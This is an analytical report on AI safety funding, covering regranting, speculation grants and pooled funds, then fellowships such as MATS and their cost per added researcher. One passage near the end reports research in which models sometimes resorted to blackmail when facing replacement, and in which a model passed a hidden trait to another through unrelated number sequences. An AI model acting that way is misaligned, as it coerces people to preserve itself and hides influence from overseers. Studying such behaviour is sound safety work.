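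Even if the list had been published, it might have been too imprecise to show a large change in the standard. Another reader pointed out that staff had compiled it quickly to find a cutoff, and suggested treating each grant's position as accurate only to within one tier. By Karnofsky's figures, moving the cutoff by one tier, from 4 to 5, would raise the share of past spending that qualified from 40% to 70%.

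## Do regranting, speculation grants and pooled funds move money faster?

Coefficient Giving ended 2025 with more promising technical AI safety proposals than its three grantmakers could investigate. Other funders have tried to get around this limit by letting people outside their staff choose grants. In regranting, a funder gives each of these people a budget. A speculation grant is a fast grant that an individual evaluator makes before a decision in a slower funding round. A pooled fund combines several donors' money under one set of grantmakers.

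Regranting and speculation grants can get a small sum to a researcher within weeks, sometimes days. For larger sums, they have been no faster than a well-run public call with paid staff. The main funders that use these methods gave roughly $55 million in 2025, equal to around 13% of Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety.

### Regranting at the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly $1 billion. EA Forum's *Future Fund* lists five people on the team.

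FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund’s regranting program* (2022) describes a program that invited 21 part-time regrantors and typically gave each between $250,000 and a few million dollars to spend within about six months. A regrantor found a project, dealt with the recipient and sent the fund a recommendation. Staff checked it mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and compliance with charity rules, and left the regrantor to judge the project's quality. Staff were less likely to approve organizations that other funders in effective altruism already supported, because they wanted to find projects they would otherwise miss. The fund paid regrantors according to the quality and volume of their grants.

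In June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reviewed its first months and compared regranting with two other methods. By April, its regranting program had more than 100 regrantors and over $100 million set aside. It also had more than 60 "grant recommenders", who could propose grants but had no budget.

| Method, to mid-June 2022 | Grants | Total ($ million) | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | 31 | $185,000 |
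| Open call for applications | 69 | 27 | $390,000 |
| Staff's own choices | 25 | 73 | $2.9 million |

Staff usually decided on a regrantor's recommendation within 72 hours. Even so, the small team moved more than twice as much money through its own 25 grants as all the regrantors did through 168. About two-thirds of the regrants were for less than $50,000, totaling only $2 million. Eleven regrants of $500,000 or more made up roughly three-quarters of the regranted money.

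Regranting was better at reaching many projects. Regrantors made 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants and supplied more than half of its AI money. The open call drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks but went somewhat worse than the staff expected. The staff estimated that their other activities produced more than twice as much value for the time spent.

The fund had partly randomized who received a budget and who could only recommend grants. Comparing the two groups' grants a few years later might have shown whether giving people a budget led to better choices. The trial was due to end around the start of October. FTX collapsed in November and the fund closed, apparently without publishing a final evaluation.

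Some recipients lost money they were counting on. Others had already received it but feared forced repayment or felt morally obliged to return it, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, agreed in 2023 to give back about $27 million. Open Philanthropy, which was raising its funding bar because of FTX's collapse, invited affected groups to apply for help. Groups that wanted to set FTX money aside for its creditors could also apply, but Open Philanthropy did not offer to insure them against future demands for repayment. These problems came from the donor's failure rather than from regranting, and the grants that staff had chosen were just as exposed. Dividing the money among 100 regrantors did not reduce this risk because it all still came from one donor.

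### Manifund's smaller version

Manifund, founded in 2023, collects money from donors and gives experts, mostly in AI safety, budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to regrant. These regrantors typically make grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Manifund says a grant can go from recommendation to the recipient's bank account in under a week. It publishes the regrantor, the recipient, the amount and the reasons for each grant. The Future Fund, by contrast, did not publish its list of regrantors, which protected them from lobbying but left outsiders unsure whom to approach.

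Manifund made 234 grants worth about $6 million in 2025, only some of them through its regranting program, with roughly one full-time employee. Its *Where regrantors give* shows 331 regrants totaling $5.1 million over the program's life, an average of about $15,000. Regrantors used $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget in the cycle that began in spring 2025, so they had little trouble finding recipients at this scale.

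A small grant can have a larger effect if it helps a project attract other donors. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* gives the example of Timaeus, an AI safety research group. Manifund's regrantors were its first funders, though not its largest. Their published reasons for funding it were useful evidence when Timaeus applied to bigger funders, and in 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $276,000 for it. Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* describes a survey of AI safety research that began with $8,000 from one regrantor. A mention on a forum then led Open Philanthropy to pay for the rest.

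These cases show how local knowledge can reach a large funder. However, Manifund chose the examples, and we can't tell from a few successes how many early grants failed. Timaeus might have found its later funders anyway, in which case the regrants saved it some months but did not change the outcome.

### How speculation grants work

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) held two funding rounds a year from 2020 to 2023. It has since held one main round a year, which takes six to eight months. *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* explains how the fund gets some money out sooner. About 40 people, called Speculators, share a combined budget of around $20 million, up from an initial $4 million. Each can recommend grants up to a set limit, often $400,000, but never holds the money.

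An applicant fills in one form for both the fast grant and the main round. Any Speculator can approve the fast grant alone, in as little as a week, though there is no deadline for a decision. Most organizations receive the money within a month of approval. The fund later evaluates the same application in the main round, subtracts any fast grant already paid from the total recommended there, and recommends paying the difference. If the fast grant was larger, the fund recommends no further payment, and the applicant keeps the full fast grant.

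The main round also determines how much each Speculator can spend next. Its evaluators estimate how valuable each early grant was, compared with the best dollar in the round. If V is a grant's estimated value, ΣV is the total for all the early grants, and B is the amount Tallinn sets aside for refilling budgets, then:

new budget = old budget − grant + B × V / ΣV

Suppose the round's early grants are worth $3 million by this measure and Tallinn sets B at $6 million. A Speculator with $400,000 makes a $50,000 grant, and the evaluators judge its dollars 60% as valuable as the best one. V is then $30,000, so the Speculator gets back $60,000 and ends with $410,000. A colleague who also starts with $400,000, but whose $50,000 grant scores 20%, gets back $20,000 and ends with $370,000.

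This rewards Speculators for predicting what the evaluators will like, which isn't the same as finding projects that succeed. Speculators can fund projects the evaluators will dislike, but then they have less to give next time.

By the end of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, about $6.7 million had already gone out as speculation grants, nearly a fifth of the money the fund expected to distribute. Seven organizations that were also chosen for funding in the main round had received a total of $590,000 more in early grants than was recommended for them in that round, or about 9% of the early money, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). That is a small cost for faster funding, but the figure seems to leave out early grants to applicants that were rejected completely in the main round, which would be the worst mistakes.

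Speculation grants now also filter applications for the main round. Only applications with one are guaranteed consideration, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. About half of the early grants to organizations on the 2025 list were for $40,000 or less. Principles of Intelligence, a research group listed under its older name PIBBSS, received $20,000 early and a total recommendation of just over $1 million. For groups like this, the early grant mostly served to get them into the main round, and they still had to wait for nearly all of their money.

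### From stated preferences to grants

In the main round, each evaluator draws a curve for every application they want to fund, showing how much good an extra dollar would do as the applicant's total grows. The evaluators then take turns giving money to the most valuable opportunity left on their own curves, according to *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, has been an evaluator in four of the fund's rounds.

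An invented example shows the effect. Ana and Ben each have $300,000 to give to three projects, in steps of $100,000. The numbers are each donor's estimates of how much good a step would do.

| Evaluator and project | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: Maple | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Ana: Oak | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Ana: Pine | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: Maple | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben: Oak | 0 | 0 | 0 |
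| Ben: Pine | 9 | 8 | 3 |

Ana goes first and gives to Maple (10), and Ben gives to Pine (9). Ana now values Oak's first step (8) above Maple's second (7), so she funds Oak. Ben gives to Pine again (8), and Ana returns to Maple (7). Ben values Maple's third step at only 1, so he gives his last $100,000 to Pine (3). Maple ends with $200,000, Oak with $100,000 and Pine with $300,000.

If Ana and Ben had worked separately, Ben would have spent his last $100,000 on Maple, not knowing that Ana had already funded it twice. Maple would have had $300,000, although neither saw much use for the last third. Taking turns avoids this duplication. It also lets either of them fund a project that the other thinks is worthless, whereas a committee that needed both to agree would have backed only Maple.

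In the real process, Tallinn also draws curves for the evaluators themselves, which determine how much money each of them directs. In 2025 there were 12 evaluators in three groups, plus an artificial one that averaged everyone's curves. The "Freedom" group was meant to handle $2 million to $4 million but directed $14 million of the $34.3 million total. More than a third of the recipients had support from only one of the three groups. The method therefore funded work that a consensus would probably have rejected, but it also let the three people in the Freedom group direct about 41% of the money.

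The curves can also show where extra money would go, so they are an unusually direct measure of room for more funding. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) calculates how the same evaluators would allocate another $5 million or $15 million. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, would receive $220,000 of an extra $5 million and $1.2 million of an extra $15 million.

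Evaluators have little time to draw these curves well. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 round had over 200 applications after the filter. The fund asks each evaluator for about 30 hours, which allows nine minutes per application and leaves no time for meetings. Mowshowitz spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still thought the process "was clearly breaking down". Applications for the main round closed on April 22, and the fund published its recommendations 161 days later. Payments could take until the end of the year.

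### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka helped design the software behind speculation grants and later criticized Open Philanthropy's narrower funding. In 2026 his organization, Lightcone Infrastructure, started a platform meant to offer the same kind of round to any large donor, four times a year. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, and two pooled funds planned to give about $2 million each.

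The platform is meant to solve a timing problem among donors. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* points out that investors want to be early because early money buys a larger share of a company, while donors would rather be late because if someone else pays for a project, they can spend their own money on something else. If every donor waits, the project is delayed.

Lightcone Commons therefore divides the cost of a project in proportion to what each donor is giving in the round. Suppose one donor is giving $6 million and wants a project to receive $100,000, while another is giving $2 million and wants it to receive $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, paying $75,000 and $25,000. The second donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Donors can see the likely result before they commit. Once they lock in their choices, they must pay within two months or lose the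 right to take part again.

Donors can choose projects themselves or follow evaluators, who don't have to read every application or attend meetings. An evaluator earns 2% of the money directed through their recommendations, or $40,000 on $2 million. The platform charges another 3%. The evaluators' fee should attract people who would not evaluate grants as volunteers, but they earn it by winning donors' confidence, whether or not the grants they recommend turn out well.

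Applications for Lightcone Commons' first round closed on August 23, with decisions due two months later and payment about a month after that. It has since decided the first grants. Applicants who missed the deadline could wait up to five months, and one reader complained that this was slower than other major grantmakers. Habryka replied that only the first round needed a fixed deadline, and said he hoped to move to monthly rounds and cut the average decision time to two or three weeks. It is too early to tell whether evaluators can keep up with monthly rounds, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators struggled with one round a year. The platform will also let individuals make immediate grants from budgets that donors give them.

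### Two pooled funds

The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. It takes donations from the public, and a small group of fund managers decides on the grants, which are about $5,000 to $200,000 and go mainly to individuals and new projects. Its published records are detailed for the early years. In their report *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues list $982,469 in grants to 18 recipients, an average of about $55,000. The same report announced a switch from fixed rounds to rolling applications, which should shorten the wait for applicants who would have just missed a deadline.

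The managers' time soon became the limit. That report was "substantially delayed", and the next one had shorter explanations because there were more grants and too little time, according to Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021*. The fund has not published a payout report for a long time. It now gives about $3 million a year, has roughly one full-time employee and is in a transitional period that may delay funding. Lightcone Commons imported some of its recent applications in 2026, so applicants no longer depend entirely on the fund's managers.

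Small grants from the Long-Term Future Fund can still be expensive for the amount of work they fund, because its managers often offered new recipients about 70% of what they would earn in industry. At that rate, $55,000 pays for only a few months of work by someone with a salary offer from a large technology company.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is newer and has published less information. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, founded it in 2023 to pool money from several donors and fill urgent gaps quickly. It has raised about $30 million in three years and has roughly one full-time employee, but it has not reported how much it has paid out or how long it takes to decide. It has also put some of its money into the UK government's Alignment Project, so that money passes through two sets of grantmakers before it reaches researchers. UK AISI, the institute that runs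 the project, received more than 800 applications and announced a first group of 60 recipients.

### Sums, staff and waiting times

The table compares these funders with Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team. The waiting times start at different points, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Money | Typical grant | Wait | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund regranting | $2 million in the 2025 cycle | $5,000–$50,000 | Under a week from recommendation to payment | About 1 staff member, plus regrantors |
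| Speculation grants | $6.7 million in the 2025 round | Half were $40,000 or less | A week or more for a decision, then about a month for payment | About 40 Speculators |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | $34.3 million in 2025, including most of the speculation grants | $390,000 on average | 6–8 months | 12 evaluators and about 8 staff |
| Lightcone Commons | $15–25 million expected in the first round | Varies | 2 months from deadline to decision, then about 1 month | Paid evaluators and about 2 staff |
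| Long-Term Future Fund | About $3 million a year | $5,000–$200,000 | Currently subject to delays | About 1 staff member, plus fund managers |
| Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $10 million a year | Not published | Not published | About 1 staff member |
| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety | $157 million in 2025 | Under $800,000 on average | About 2 months under its 2025 call | 3 grantmakers |

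Manifund's one-week turnaround starts when a regrantor recommends a grant, so it excludes the time the regrantor spent finding and judging the project and the time the researcher spent trying to meet a regrantor. Regranting is the fastest route for someone who already knows a regrantor, but someone without contacts may get an answer sooner from an ordinary public call. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a $10 million request for proposals, promised a first reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight.

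In 2025, Coefficient Giving's three grantmakers each handled about $26,000 per working hour, assuming a 2,000-hour year. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 12 evaluators spent 30 hours each, they directed about $95,000 per hour of evaluator time. The second figure overstates the fund's efficiency because it leaves out the time spent by the Speculators and the fund's own staff, and the extra hours that evaluators such as Mowshowitz put in. The higher figure may also just mean that the evaluators looked less carefully.

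### Local knowledge and its drawbacks

Regrantors usually know people through working with them, which is also how conflicts of interest usually arise. Manifund was less enthusiastic about a regrant to MATS, a large training program for AI safety researchers, than about the same regrantor's grants to people he had mentored there. The mentees were less visible to other funders and he was well placed to judge them, but he also had a reason to want them to succeed. Publishing the reasons for each grant lets others check for favoritism, but it doesn't show them who was equally good but unknown to the regrantor.

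Larger rounds have the same problem because the field is small. Two of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main-track evaluators in 2025 were leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group for which the round recommended $1.6 million. Only $46,000 of this came from the main track, and 97% came from the Freedom group, which included neither of them. That separation is reassuring, but the evaluators were still judging people they worked alongside.

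The funders' judgments also vary less than their number suggests. Mowshowitz, Habryka and Nate Soares, one of the two institute leaders, are Speculators as well as Lightcone Commons evaluators. Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, is also the largest named donor to the first Lightcone round, and in 2021 gave $675,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund. Several funders may therefore reject a project because the same few people dislike it. The funders may also share a financial risk. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI, so a crash in AI companies could hurt several funders at once, as FTX's collapse did.

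Nobody has shown whether regranting, speculation grants and pooled funds achieve more or less per dollar than grants from a staffed foundation. Speculators' scores are based on the opinions of later evaluators, often formed within months and before the work was finished. A better test would follow both funded and rejected applicants for several years and have their results judged by people who did not know which funding method was used.

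These methods seem easier to expand. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that a foundation has to hire, train and manage every new grantmaker, but can give a promising regrantor a small budget and increase that budget if the grants are good. Some regrantors also learn from the work. Joel Becker became a regrantor in 2023 and joined METR's technical staff in 2025.

Coefficient Giving thinks that moving grantmakers to another organization may save little time. If a new fund hires someone who would otherwise have worked at Coefficient Giving, the field has no more people who can judge grants. A staffed funder can also remove some delays itself, as Coefficient Giving did when it changed how it approved grants under its 2025 call. An intermediary adds capacity only if it attracts people who would not take a foundation job, such as researchers willing to spend a few hours a week on grants. Funders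 still disagree about how far these part-time evaluators can replace permanent staff.

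## How well do fellowships turn AI safety grants into researchers?

Faster grants produce more research only if people are available to do it. Many new AI safety researchers enter the field through a fellowship, in which they try the work under an experienced researcher for about three to six months. The program selects fellows, pays them a stipend and matches them with mentors, who often suggest the projects. Fellows usually also get some money for computing power, and program staff help them look for a job or a grant afterward.

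The best-known programs report that about 80% of their alumni work in AI safety. Some of those alumni would have entered the field anyway, so that rate alone doesn't show how many researchers a grant adds. An added researcher could plausibly cost $50,000 or $400,000, depending on how many would have entered without a fellowship.

### The growth of MATS

The largest of these programs is MATS, which runs in Berkeley and London. Open Philanthropy's first grant to what became MATS was $250,000 in 2019, when the program was a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The first cohort began about two years later, in the winter of 2021–22. By Berger's account, it had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff.

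According to MATS, its fifth cohort, in winter 2023–24, had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, and its tenth, in summer 2026, had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The number of fellows per cohort grew more than twelvefold in the first two years and nearly doubled in the next two and a half. MATS (2026) also announced a third yearly cohort, starting that autumn, with new tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organizations. At 120 fellows each, three cohorts would train 360 people a year.

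MATS has had no trouble finding applicants. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 1,184 completed applications for the sixth cohort and 2,210 for the tenth, with a dip to 878 in between. MATS made offers to about 120 of the tenth cohort's applicants, or roughly 5%.

In an appeal to donors, Ryan Kidd of MATS put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. At that price, 360 fellows would cost about $14.7 million a year, or 9% of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety in 2025. In summer 2026 MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, as well as housing, meals, travel and a research manager.

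Newer cohorts may cost much more. MATS (2026) offers $6,400 a month for the cohort starting in January 2027, plus up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical tracks. That comes to as much as $62,000 over 12 weeks, before housing and staff.

It is unclear how much a higher stipend helps. In a 2024 survey of alumni, 30% said they would have come without any stipend, and MATS had earlier cut its rate from $40 to $30 an hour because of similar feedback. But a survey of alumni excludes people who stayed away because the pay was too low, and they may include the experienced professionals the field most needs.

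### What alumni do next

The 2024 MATS alumni survey is the most detailed public record of what early fellows went on to do. Seventy-two alumni responded, 46% of those in the first four cohorts. About half of the respondents were working or interning on alignment or control, two branches of technical safety research. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

Together these groups make up 78% of respondents. The true share would be 36% if none of the people who didn't reply had stayed in the field, and 90% if all of them had. People who stay in a field are probably more likely to answer a survey about it, so 78% is more likely to be too high than too low.

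Kidd and Berger both give a more recent figure of about 80%. It comes from MATS, where Berger disclosed that his wife works as a research manager. The one outside check, Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, examined the profiles of 647 current fellows and alumni from nine fellowships, a third of them from MATS, and also found that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety. Clay produced that estimate quickly, with AI tools and no formal definition of safety work, and calls it only a rough guide. The sample also left out anyone who didn't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who left the field have less reason to mention it.

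Some people work in AI safety without having a job in the field. Independent researchers often live on short grants, and one former fellow told MATS that this was too stressful to try again. Clay found that 11% of the people in the sample went on to another fellowship. The share was 20% for ERA, a program that covers both technical research and policy.

A second fellowship can be a sensible way to finish a career change, but funders then pay twice to train one person. If both programs count that person as a success, adding up their successes overstates their combined effect.

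### Longer and more expensive programs

Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, runs the five-month *Astra Fellowship*, which lists a stipend of $8,400 a month and, for fellows who run experiments, about $15,000 a month for computing. Its first cohort found jobs at research groups such as Redwood Research and METR, at AI companies, and at the British and American government institutes that test AI systems.

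AI companies have started their own fellowships. Anthropic began with a pilot for 10 to 15 people and now reports more than 200 fellows since early 2025. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial summary of the terms, lists a weekly stipend of $3,850. OpenAI started a similar program in September 2026, with workspace at Constellation.

| Program | Length | Fellows | Stipend and computing per fellow | Reported outcome |
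|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | About 120 | $27,000 | About 80% of pre-2025 alumni work in AI safety |
| Astra | 5 months | Not stated | $42,000, or about $117,000 with computing | Over 80% of the first cohort work full-time in AI safety |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Over 200 since early 2025 | About $127,000 | Over 35% joined Anthropic to work on AI safety |

Computing accounts for much of the difference in cost. The table leaves out housing, offices, staff and mentors' time, so none of these figures is a full budget. Anthropic pays for its own program without philanthropic money.

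Policy fellowships are harder to compare because they publish less about costs. The largest in Clay's sample had 118 people and is run by GovAI, an AI governance research center. About 10% of them did another fellowship afterward, close to the average for all nine programs. Hiring managers told MATS that policy candidates need direct experience of government more than another research project, so a good policy fellowship may look more like a placement in a congressional office than like MATS.

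### The cost of an added researcher

Let c be the program's cost per fellow, p the share of fellows who work in AI safety afterward, and q the share who would have done so at the same date without the fellowship. The program adds p − q researchers per fellow, so:

cost per added researcher = c / (p − q)

The best evidence on q, the share of fellows who would have done alignment research anyway, comes from MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort. When asked what they would have done without the program, 24% of fellows chose alignment research without a mentor, 13% chose alignment research with one, and 21% chose another job in technology. The first two shares add up to a q of about 37%. With p at 80% and Kidd's cost of $40,800 per fellow, each added researcher costs about $95,000 ($40,800 divided by p − q).

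The table keeps p at 80% and varies q. The last column uses $120,000 per fellow, roughly the cost of the longer programs, including computing.

| Share who would have entered anyway (q) | Cost per added researcher at $40,800 per fellow | Cost per added researcher at $120,000 per fellow |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $51,000 | $150,000 |
| 20% | $68,000 | $200,000 |
| 37% | $95,000 | $279,000 |
| 50% | $136,000 | $400,000 |
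| 60% | $204,000 | $600,000 |
| 70% | $408,000 | $1,200,000 |

As q rises and p − q approaches zero, the cost rises slowly at first and then very steeply. Underestimating q by ten percentage points matters little if q is near 20%, but if q is near 60% the true cost is double the estimate. Overestimating p has the same effect. If only 60% of fellows stay and q is 37%, the cost at MATS rises from $95,000 to $177,000.

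The survey answers could be wrong in either direction. Some fellows who planned to do research alone would have run out of money and left, which would make q lower than 37%. Others would have taken a technology job and moved into AI safety a year or two later, which would make q higher. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants in summer 2026 had applied before. Many people evidently keep trying after a rejection, and some will enter the field by another route.

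The effect of funding ten more places at MATS depends on the next ten people on the waiting list. They may be less likely than the average fellow to find a job afterward, but they may also be less likely to enter the field without help, so the cost per added researcher could be higher or lower.

The formula leaves out how much sooner fellows enter the field. Someone who enters a year earlier because of a fellowship adds a year of work, but counts as zero after the date they would have entered anyway. If the most important decisions about AI come soon, that extra year could be most of the benefit.

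Even at $95,000, training costs little compared with employing the researcher afterward. A nonprofit researcher at the top of the 2023 pay range, $400,000 a year, earned that much in less than three months. A funder who pays only for training therefore has to rely on someone else to cover most of the cost of adding a researcher.

### Selection or training?

A program that admits 5% of its applicants would have impressive alumni even if it taught them nothing. To assess how well it selects applicants, MATS (2026) analyzed five cohorts, comparing applications with the ratings that mentors later gave. Information from the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts MATS could test. Scores on a standard coding test strongly predicted admission but were unrelated to mentors' ratings.

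This makes it less likely that MATS simply picks people who would have succeeded anyway, but it doesn't prove that the training works. Everyone with a rating had already passed a demanding selection process, and differences within such a similar group are hard to predict. Mentors also rated how well fellows performed during the program, not how much they learned from it.

Of the 123 alumni who replied to a 2025 MATS survey, 32 credited the program with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Skill was the most common answer, but most of the benefits alumni listed would help them get hired rather than do better research. Helping fellows get hired is still valuable if employers would otherwise choose worse candidates, but it adds less to the field if an equally good applicant would have taken the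 job.

MATS could test this fairly cheaply by following the roughly 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list. Because selection is so imprecise, they probably resemble the fellows who narrowly got in. Comparing the two groups three years later would directly estimate p − q.

### How mentors limit growth

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, who described a major shortage of senior people able to supervise others, even at organizations that had money to hire. Employers therefore look for people who can work with almost no guidance, which few beginners can do.

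A simple model shows how this limits growth. Let M be the number of mentors in a given year, k the number of fellows each one trains per year, s the share of fellows who eventually become mentors, L the number of years this takes, and a the share of mentors who stop each year. Then:

M(t) = (1 − a) × M(t − 1) + s × k × M(t − L)

The first term is the mentors who continue, and the second is former fellows who have become ready to mentor. Suppose each mentor trains two fellows a year and 10% of mentors stop. The number of mentors, and with it the intake of fellows, eventually grows at these yearly rates:

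| Share of fellows who become mentors | Ready after 1 year | Ready after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 30% | 18% |
| 30% | 50% | 27% |

At 5%, new mentors only replace those who stop, so the system cannot grow however much money goes to stipends. Above that level, growth depends heavily on how long fellows take to become mentors. A program can shorten that delay by asking recent fellows to mentor, but alumni told MATS that inexperienced mentors and mentors with little time were the least useful.

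The number of MATS mentors rose fivefold between winter 2023–24 and summer 2026, or about 90% a year, which is much faster than the model allows. Former fellows can't account for all of that growth, so the program must have recruited many established researchers who had not mentored for it before. The supply of such researchers is limited. MATS's 100 mentors equal about a sixth of the 600 people estimated to work on technical AI safety in 2025, although some of the mentors work on policy.

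The average number of fellows per mentor also fell, from about three to just over one. This may mean that fellows now get more attention, or that mentors have less time to give. Either way, the program now needs many more mentors for each new place.

Research managers can partly relieve the shortage of mentors by helping junior researchers plan projects and solve everyday problems, which lets mentors concentrate on scientific advice. If this let each mentor train three fellows instead of two, growth in the model would rise from 18% to 27% a year, assuming that 20% of fellows become mentors after three years. But research managers are also scarce. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) reports that most people drawn to the field want to do research themselves. It adds that good managers don't need to be great researchers, so programs can recruit experienced project managers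 and coaches from other fields.

### How many people work on AI safety?

The most detailed count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). Its author searched for organizations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many full-time staff worked on safety at each. The organization totals for earlier years below are based on when the listed organizations opened and closed.

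| Year | Technical organizations | Technical staff | Policy and other staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16 | No estimate | No estimate |
| 2022 | 39 | 300 | 100 |
| 2024 | 61 | No estimate | No estimate |
| September 2025 | 67 | 600 | 500 |

The staff estimates imply growth of about 40% a year from 2022 to 2025. Some of that is probably due to a more thorough search in 2025. A curve fitted to the technical staff numbers since 2010 gives 21% a year. The organization totals may be too low, since a search in 2025 would easily miss a small group that closed in 2021.

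Researchers who read the analysis found both undercounts and overcounts. One at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, not ten. Another said only about a quarter of the 25 people listed for a Cambridge center worked on relevant topics. The list also left out several Chinese groups and academics who study AI safety without using that label.

Counts of staff at AI companies vary even more. The 2025 analysis lists 25 people at OpenAI, including policy staff. *AI safety 373 people*, a commentary on Olson's March 2026 column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), puts the column's tally of safety staff at 373, or 3.4% of the companies' employees, with about 200 of them at OpenAI. OpenAI's safety staff probably didn't grow eightfold in six months. The column didn't define "safety role", and a broad definition can include content moderators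 as well as people who study deceptive AI systems.

There seems to be no count of the whole field for 2026. If the field kept growing at 40%, it would have reached about 1,500 people by September, but that year's rapid rise in funding could have pushed the number higher.

### Are there enough jobs?

The field added about 230 staff a year between 2022 and 2025, according to the 2025 estimates. If MATS trains 360 people a year and 80% stay in the field, it alone will supply about 290 a year. Some will found organizations or start a doctorate, and new grants should create more jobs than before. But other fellowships are growing too, so graduates may soon outnumber entry-level jobs.

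Experienced professionals who want to move into AI safety already find it hard to get jobs. *New talent is coming to AI safety* is based on 25 interviews, 18 with professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders of organizations and recruitment specialists. One organization received 670 applications for a single post. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Yet employers left posts open for months, and some said they would rather hire nobody than the wrong person.

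MATS's interviews help explain why most fellows find work even though employers reject so many applicants. Employers trust the judgment of people they know, and a mentor who has worked with a fellow for three months can give a far better reference than a professor. The fellowship is in effect a long job trial. Some employers wanted a four-week version, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but leave little time for research.

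The cost per added researcher is higher if fellows mostly take jobs that other suitable people would have filled. If d is the share of fellows' jobs for which this is true, that cost is the earlier estimate divided by 1 − d. With d at one half, the $95,000 estimate becomes $190,000. Fellowships add the most in specialties where employers can't otherwise fill posts, because d is close to zero there.

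Managers told MATS that AI tools help senior engineers more than junior ones, who often accept poor code without noticing its flaws. They expected less demand for junior technical work within two to five years, and more for people who can choose good research questions. A program that mainly trains people to carry out a mentor's ideas may be preparing them for jobs that AI will soon do.

Another concern is that grants train people for the companies building the most powerful systems. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the sample, or around 30 people, worked at such companies outside their safety teams. In MATS's 2024 survey, only 1.4% of respondents worked on making AI more capable. These shares are small, but people who have moved to such work may be less willing to say so. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in machine learning performance and reinforcement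 learning as well as safety, so future figures for company fellowships may mix safety research with general AI development.

Many more fellows join AI companies' safety teams. This can be valuable because those teams work on the most advanced models and can change how a company trains and releases them. But AI companies can afford to train their own recruits, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do. When a charity pays instead, part of its grant may replace money that a company would have spent. Philanthropic fellowships are therefore likely to add more when their graduates go to nonprofits, universities and governments.

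### Has research kept pace with staff?

By 2026, MATS's 446 fellows had contributed to more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations, or about one paper for every three fellows. In the 2024 survey, 68% of alumni had published some alignment research, most commonly as a post on the forum LessWrong. When asked about MATS's effect on their publication, 78% said it possibly or probably would not have happened without the program, and 8% said MATS had made it much better.

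Larger cohorts don't seem to have reduced quality. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports average mentor ratings of 7.2 out of 10 for the sixth cohort and 7.5 for the ninth. But mentors may grade against what they expect of a beginner, and different mentors rated each cohort.

Publication records support the same conclusion. About three-quarters of fellows in each of the sixth and seventh cohorts had published by the time of the analysis, even though the seventh had less time to do so. The share was 59% for the eighth cohort and 14% for the ninth, whose fellows had only about six months. The shorter time to publish could be hiding a real decline in the later cohorts, and it will take another year or two to tell.

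Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship. One group tested 16 leading models in simulated companies and found that models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Another showed that a model can pass a trait, such as a preference for owls, to a second model through number sequences unrelated to the trait. Both projects relied on Anthropic's mentors and computing budgets, so the fellows deserve only part of the credit, and the company might have done some of the work without them.

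There is much less evidence for the field as a whole. Estimated staff numbers nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, but there is no matching count of papers, so it is unclear whether output kept pace. A count would also be a poor measure of output, because it would give a minor extension of a known result the same weight as a method that AI companies adopt, and leave out confidential work inside companies and governments.

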